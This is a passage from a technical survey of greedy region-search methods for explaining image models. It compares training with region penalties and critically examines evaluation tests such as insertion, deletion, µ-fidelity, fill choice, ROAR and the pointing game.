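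The search has no gradient, so the method keeps the selected order fixed and adjusts the network to lower the penalties. In the branch example, the network is trained to respond less to the branch alone and more to the photograph without it. The gradient of the redundancy penalty treats F(S_{r−1}) as a constant, so the network can lower this penalty only by lowering F(S_r), the score of the whole prefix. If the prefix consists of the beak and a leaf, training also discourages the response to the beak.

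Chen and colleagues tested the method on Saliency-Bench, a set of COCO photographs with object annotations, and on ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with object masks. They also trained networks using the same masks only to alter the training images, either by randomly removing the background or by replacing it with one from another photograph. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

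| Data and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Background removal | Background replacement | Region penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
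| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |

The penalties beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six rows, but they beat both ways of altering the images in only three. Anyone who has the masks can get the largest gain, almost 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, without any region search. For ViT and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S, the penalties do better than altering the images. With ViT, this is mostly because altering the backgrounds hurts performance, as the penalties gain only 0.39 points over ordinary fine-tuning. With ResNet-101, an older approach that aligns a gradient-based map with the mask reaches 72.74 per cent, close to the new method's 73.14.

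After training, the explanations also overlap more with the masks, as measured by the pointing game, which checks whether the attributed region lies on the annotated object. With LiMA as the explanation method, the rate rises in all six comparisons, for example from 45.3 to 56.0 per cent for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. Training directly encourages this result, so independent checks with other explanation methods are more informative. With RISE or a gradient-based method, the rate rises in five of six comparisons on Saliency-Bench. Chen and colleagues caution that such agreement doesn't prove that the network relies on the object.

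In an ablation on Saliency-Bench, the deviation penalty accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gain for CLIP and ResNet-101. Chen and colleagues conclude that the redundancy penalty has little effect on accuracy, but for ViT it adds 3.3 points, more than the 2.1 points from the deviation penalty.

They also tried the method on AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that operates Android apps by clicking. The prior was a box around the correct button, and EAGLE ranked the regions. Click success was 84.61 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.15 when training also hid or blurred areas outside the box, 87.69 with reinforcement learning, and 89.23 with the region penalties. These rates match 55, 56, 57 and 58 successes in 65 tasks, so each increase may reflect only one more successful task. They ran each training method only once and describe the experiment as preliminary.

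The method also assumes that the prior contains all the legitimate evidence. A road is often good evidence of a car, so a network that learns to ignore roads may do worse on a distant, blurry car. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe their priors as weak and possibly incomplete.

### Keeping evidence stable under transformations

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* also uses greedy region search during training, but aims to keep a model's evidence consistent under geometric transformations. A classifier might recognise a bird by its beak in the original photograph and by the branch after a rotation. A loss based only on the label does not penalise this switch, because the answer is the same both times, but a constraint on the evidence can discourage it.

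Consistency and agreement with a prior are different requirements. If a classifier relies on the branch in both the original and the rotated image, its evidence is perfectly consistent, because the branch rotates with the bird. If it switches from the beak to the wing, its evidence is inconsistent, but *Where Not to Learn* does not penalize it because both parts are inside the bird's mask.

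## What the evaluation scores measure

Most of the evidence for greedy region search comes from insertion and deletion scores, which average the model's responses to partly masked images. The search uses the same responses to choose its regions, so a good score shows first of all that the search optimised them well. The score is evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what drives the model's output, only if responses to masked images reveal how the model handled the original one.

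### The overlap between search and test

Let g_t be the gain in the response G at step t. The response to the first t regions is G(∅) plus the first t gains, so

insertion = G(∅) + (1/n) · [n·g_1 + (n − 1)·g_2 + … + 1·g_n].

In the insertion score, the first gain counts n times and the last counts once. For the bird, the gains of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.02 give (1.50 + 0.40 + 0.02)/3 = 0.64, the score from the first section. At each step, greedy search on G takes the largest gain available, and that gain gets the largest remaining weight.

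The overlap is just as close for the two-sided score, F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V \ S). Averaging it over the prefixes P_t of an order gives

(1/n) · [F(P_1) + … + F(P_n)] = insertion − deletion + G(V).

G(V) is the same for every order, so choosing regions to maximize F at each step is a stepwise way to maximize the difference between the two test scores. For the bird, the average of the F values 0.77, 1.32 and 1.44 is 1.177, which equals the difference between the test scores (0.64 − 0.183) plus G(V) (0.72). This equality is exact if the test uses the same regions and mask as the search and weights all steps equally. Gu and colleagues nearly meet these conditions in their PhaseWin experiments, and they call greedy search the "strongest raw optimizer" for the insertion and deletion protocol.

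Text explanations have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, a method that scores tokens by the effect of zeroing them, should in theory be the upper bound on both tests. The paper therefore counts how often the predicted label flips, instead of measuring changes in probability. This reduces the overlap between the method and the tests but discards information. With two classes, a drop in the predicted label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

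Insertion also averages over subset sizes that a user may never see. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the order with the best insertion score starts with the best subset of every size if these subsets are nested, but they are not always nested. In the example where an eye and a beak give 0.6 together and nothing alone, while the background always adds 0.1, the best single region is the background and the best pair is the eye and the beak, so no order can start with both.

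Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search for a subset of a fixed size. Their method, TRACE, samples subsets of exactly k regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and shifts the sampling towards regions that recur in them. In one example, starting the order with TRACE's subset raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889, so ordinary greedy search had found an order far from the best. They also test whether applying the subset's mask once corrects a vision-language model's wrong answer about an image, which it did in 94 per cent of cases for one model and 96 per cent for another. This test is closer to what a user of a short explanation cares about. But masking an arbitrary part of an image can also change the answer, so these rates need comparing with those for random masks of the same size.

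### Is it legitimate to optimise the test?

Møller and colleagues argue that if insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness, optimising them directly is a principled way to find faithful explanations, even though the same scores are used to test the method. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to rank all the pixels of an image in one pass. Each training step draws a size k at random, adds Gumbel noise to the ranking, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, fills in the rest and adjusts the ranking network to raise the explained model's response. Every size is equally likely, so the average response across sizes is the insertion score.

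Over four image classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It ranked only fifth on one of the four, VGG16. Møller and colleagues also used measures that Ra-NEM does not optimise:

- **Smallest deletion.** On ResNet50, masking 17 per cent of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24 per cent for RISE. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21 and 44 per cent.
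- **Stability.** Small changes to the input altered Ra-NEM's maps less than those of any other method (0.152, compared with 0.362 for RISE).
- **Randomised weights.** After randomisation of the classifier's weights, the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the old ones. A map that merely outlined the object would have stayed the same.

The first result is the most persuasive, although it also relies on masked images. The last result is easy for Ra-NEM to achieve because its network takes as input the internal features that the randomisation scrambles.

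In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) also optimised the insertion curve but reached the opposite conclusion. Their method, EQO, uses gradient descent to adjust a nested series of soft pixel masks. EQO had the highest insertion score on every architecture they tested, but its maps were fragmented and noisy, and it could make a network predict the target class from an all-black image.

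Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network used the same computation on the masked images as on the original photograph. For each photograph, they switched off the network's internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. With those channels still off, they measured the insertion score again and divided it by the normal score. For EQO, this ratio was about 0.8, so the channels that carried at least half of the original prediction accounted for only about a fifth of the insertion score, an effect they call pathway rerouting.

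Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. It restores the dependence on the original channels but loses part of the insertion gain.

This is the best argument against treating a high insertion score as sufficient, but it applies less directly to region search. Region search has less room to create artificial patterns because it can only show or hide about 50 whole regions, whereas EQO can tune every pixel. The channel test works for any ranking of pixels, so it could measure the amount of rerouting that region search causes in models whose internals are accessible.

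### µ-fidelity

A test that greedy search does not optimise would be a useful comparison. One candidate is µ-fidelity, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020. It hides random subsets of a fixed size and checks whether the attribution scores predict the damage. If a_i is the score of region i, then

µ-fidelity = the correlation, over random subsets S, between the sum of a_i for i in S and the drop G(V) − G(V \ S).

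Gu and colleagues report it for 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model. Higher is better for both scores.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 insertion | CLIP ViT-L/14 µ-fidelity | CLIP RN101 insertion | CLIP RN101 µ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.4404 | 0.1881 | 0.3495 | 0.2076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4213 | 0.1887 | 0.3540 | 0.2054 |
| IGOS++ | 0.5224 | 0.1792 | 0.2871 | 0.2219 |
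| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.1509 | 0.4627 | 0.1733 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.6755 | 0.1600 | 0.4405 | 0.1835 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1717 | 0.5981 | 0.2046 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1743 | 0.6525 | 0.2101 |

On ViT-L/14, greedy search has nearly twice the insertion score of plain gradients, but its µ-fidelity is 7 per cent lower. On RN101, its µ-fidelity is second to that of IGOS++, which has the worst insertion score of all. The large lead of greedy search on insertion therefore doesn't carry over to µ-fidelity, which it wasn't designed to optimise, though it still doesn't do badly. All the µ-fidelity correlations lie between 0.15 and 0.22, and without error bars it is hard to say how many of the differences are real.

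The result also depends on the setup. In LiMA's tests on CLIP ViT-L, Chen and colleagues report a µ-fidelity of 0.333 for their search and 0.101 for plain gradients. Gu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. One possible reason is that they average every map over superpixels before testing it, which removes much of the pixel noise from a gradient map. µ-fidelity also depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order. When Chen and colleagues replaced evenly spaced scores with scores based on marginal gains, LiMA's µ-fidelity rose from 0.321 to 0.333, even though the order of regions stayed the same.

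µ-fidelity has a more basic limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It adds up the scores of the hidden regions, but a network's output need not be a sum of separate contributions. The photograph with a beak, its reflection and a wing shows how much this can matter. The table gives the µ-fidelity of three sets of scores, first when the test hides one region at a time and then when it hides two.

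| Scores for beak, reflection, wing | Hiding one region | Hiding two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when each is hidden alone: 0.02, 0.02, 0.20 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values: 0.26, 0.26, 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| Greedy order (beak, wing, reflection), scored 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The methods with the best and worst µ-fidelity swap places when the subset size changes. The greedy order has the best insertion score of any order, but its µ-fidelity is zero at both sizes because it has to score one of two interchangeable regions above the other. A low µ-fidelity can therefore mean that an explanation has removed redundancy, as a short explanation should.

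µ-fidelity may have favourites of its own, too. HSIC-Attribution, like µ-fidelity, relies on random masking. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ResNet-101, HSIC-Attribution beats LiMA on µ-fidelity by 0.581 to 0.420 and loses on insertion by 0.445 to 0.654.

### Masked images and the choice of fill

All of these tests use images unlike any in the model's training data. If the model's response falls when a region turns black, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the black patch.

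In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 fills, the values that replace hidden pixels. The fills included constant values, noise, shuffled pixels and blurred versions of the image. The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a particular method.

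The conflict can arise even in a linear model. Suppose the output is 2x + y, with x = 1 and y = 3. Setting x to zero changes the output by 2 and setting y to zero changes it by 3, so y matters more by this measure. But the same random noise changes the output twice as much when added to x as when added to y, so x matters more by that measure. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal with a zero fill, while plain gradients are optimal with uniform noise.

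The insertion ranking was much more stable, but the reason is worrying. Insertion starts from a fully masked image, so it mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the distance from each partly filled image to its nearest training image in the network's feature space. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

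In region search, the network's response to masked images affects the explanation as well as the test. Keeping five regions out of 50 masks about 90 per cent of the image, so the claim that five regions are "enough" is a claim about how the network treats a mostly masked image.

None of the fills that Picard and colleagues tested solves the problem. Those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data, and most left the network confidently predicting some class even when they covered the whole image. Generative models can generate a plausible background, but this doesn't remove the evidence when the classifier relies on the background. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generator replaces that snow with more snow.

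They propose computing a separate fill for each network, an image that brings the activations before its last layer as close to zero as possible. This achieved a better trade-off than the other fills. However, an image that is neutral to a network when whole may not stay neutral when pieces of it are mixed with a photograph. Scores are also harder to compare between networks that use different fills.

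The fill doesn't always change the conclusion. Møller and colleagues compared three methods on ConvNeXt with noise, zero and blur fills. Ra-NEM came first each time, although its insertion score minus its deletion score fell from 0.466 with zeros to 0.261 with blurring. But comparing three methods is a much easier test of stability than comparing 15, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three fills.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which explains models that label every pixel, finds that insertion also tends to favour broader maps. A gradient method scored best on insertion, while a method based on masking regions scored best on deletion. The paper therefore uses insertion as a complementary diagnostic and doesn't rank methods by it alone.

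### Retraining tests

Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim argued in 2019, as Picard and colleagues recount, that a model could perform worse on masked images because information was lost or because the images differ from its training data. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), tries to separate the two causes. It masks the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. The new network was trained with the masks, so low accuracy probably means the masked pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

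Training a new network on masked images solves one problem, but the new network isn't the one that needed explaining, and it can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If every photograph contains a beak and its reflection, and the original network uses only the beak, a new network trained with the beaks masked will learn to use the reflections. Its accuracy will barely fall, so the beak will wrongly appear unimportant to the original network.

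The shape of the mask can also reveal the label. A network trained on images with bird-shaped holes can still recognize a bird from the shape of the hole, much as trained selectors can encode a label in their choice of features. Region search faces a further obstacle in the amount of computation it needs. At about 1,700 model calls per image, explaining ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take over two billion calls before any retraining.

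### Photographs unlike the training data

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) tests region search on photographs that may be unfamiliar to the model even before masking. The first experiment uses the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011 and three shifted sets: North American birds from another collection (NABirds), 50 non-animal categories from CIFAR-100, and CUB photographs with noise and geometric distortions. The second experiment tests explanations of Grounding DINO's detections on COCO, with CIFAR-100, the species photographs of iNaturalist, and distorted COCO images as the shifted sets.

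They also change the score that the search maximises. In place of the 2024 method's confidence score, they measure how unstable the network is on each masked image:

1. Add random noise to the weights of every layer, in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights. Use more noise if the image's features lie far from the training average.
2. Run the network and record the size of the output's gradient at each layer.
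3. Repeat this several times and average the results, which gives one number per layer.
4. Calculate how unusual these numbers are compared with those for training images, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes their normal spread into account.
5. Rescale the distances within the batch to between 0 and 1, and subtract them from 1 to get the confidence.

The idea suits the masking problem because it penalises subsets on which the network behaves erratically. But it needs gradients, so the search no longer works on black-box models. Gupta and colleagues state that their objectives are monotone and submodular, and cite the 1 − 1/e guarantee. The two-sided part alone makes this doubtful. Step 5 is also a problem, because a subset's confidence depends on the other images in the batch, so the objective isn't strictly a set function.

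The table gives insertion scores for the first experiment. All the searches use HSIC-Attribution as their prior map.

| Photographs | HSIC-Attribution, no search | 2024 search, grid | 2024 search, superpixels | Uncertainty-aware search, superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.684 | 0.683 | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| NABirds | 0.372 | 0.410 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-100 non-animals | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.311 | 0.349 |
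| Distorted CUB birds | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.380 |

Gupta and colleagues describe drops of up to 40 per cent for existing methods, but their results include larger ones. With grid regions, the insertion score of the 2024 search drops by 40 per cent on NABirds, 76 per cent on the distorted birds and 81 per cent on the non-animals. With superpixels, it drops by 28, 49 and 57 per cent respectively.

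These falls don't show that the explanations got worse. If a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on a familiar photograph and 0.4 on an unfamiliar one, the insertion score will usually fall even if the search works equally well. The score for HSIC-Attribution without any search falls even more, so the problem is not specific to subset selection. Dividing each score by the classifier's response to the full photograph would give a fairer comparison.

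The uncertainty term raises the insertion score in every row, by 2 to 12 per cent with superpixels. The choice of regions has a much larger effect. On the non-animals, replacing the grid with superpixels adds 0.181 to the insertion score, while the uncertainty term adds 0.038.

For object detection, the evidence for the new term is mostly unfavourable. It improves insertion in all eight comparisons with Visual Precision Search but worsens deletion in seven. On ordinary COCO images with superpixels from the SLICO algorithm, insertion rises from 0.351 to 0.373, while deletion worsens from 0.073 to 0.126. Measured overall by insertion minus deletion, the new term helps only on the distorted COCO images. It does worse in five of the other six comparisons and makes no real difference in the sixth.

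### Localisation tests

Localisation tests don't use masking. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point of a map, while an energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the object's box. Gu and colleagues report both for Grounding DINO's correct detections on COCO.

| Method | Insertion | Pointing game | Share of score inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
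| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| ODAM (gradient-based) | 0.310 | 54.3% | 20.3% |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.378 | 73.3% | 18.6% |
| RISE | 0.441 | 95.0% | 18.5% |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 0.479 | 98.9% | 18.4% |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 0.520 | 98.4% | 20.5% |

The pointing game ranks most methods in the same order as insertion does, which is mild support for region search because region search doesn't optimise for the pointing game. But the best methods score too close to 100 per cent to be told apart, and the two localisation tests can rank methods differently. On the rare classes of LVIS, greedy search scores 99 per cent on the pointing game and ODAM scores 61 per cent, but ODAM has a larger share of its score inside the box, 20.5 per cent against 14.4 per cent.

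Neither test measures which parts of the image the model used. A program that outlined the object without running the model would get a perfect score, and a faithful explanation of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them would fail. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a map from HSIC-Attribution covers a clownfish, but revealing those regions to the model LanguageBind does not raise its response. LiMA selects the fish together with some of the background, and the response rises. The pointing game may score both maps the same. Localisation scores are more informative for detectors, whose task is to find the object, than for classifiers.

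### Studies with people

Chen and colleagues cite the clownfish example as a reason to judge explanations "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics", and they test LiMA only with automatic measures. Leaving out human judges is reasonable if they would be asked whether a map looks right, since people will prefer the map that covers the fish.

People can do more than judge how an explanation looks. In the studies of submodular pick and L2X, workers answered questions that had correct answers. Neither these studies nor the radiologists' ranking of REAL-X's selections tested the output of greedy region search. A comparable study of region search could show people the selected regions and ask them to predict the model's answer on new photographs, such as one of a bird without its usual branch. No automatic score measures whether an explanation helps people make such predictions.

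| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | How quickly the response rises as regions appear | Greedy search optimises it; most of the score comes from unfamiliar images |
| Deletion | How quickly the response falls as regions disappear | The ranking of methods changes with the fill; duplicates keep the response high |
| µ-fidelity | Whether summed scores predict the damage from random masking | Assumes that effects add up; penalises removing redundancy; depends on subset size |
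| Smallest deletion | How little masking changes the predicted class | The mask itself may cause the change |
| Single-mask repair | Whether one mask corrects a wrong answer | Random masks may also correct some answers |
| Post-hoc accuracy | Whether the selected features keep the predicted class | A selector can choose features that signal the class but did not drive the prediction |
| Average highest confidence | The best response that any prefix of the order reaches | A search over many subsets may find support for a class the model did not predict |
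| Channel ablation | Whether the score depends on the channels behind the original prediction | Needs access to the network's internals; depends on which channels it removes |
| Randomised weights | Whether the map depends on what the model learned | A map can depend on the model and still be wrong |
| Retraining (ROAR) | Whether the removed pixels held information that the rest lacks | Tests a new network; the mask's shape can reveal the class |
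| Pointing game | Whether the top of the map falls on the object | Ignores what the model used; penalises real reliance on context |
| User studies | Whether people can do something with the explanation | People may prefer what looks right to what is faithful |
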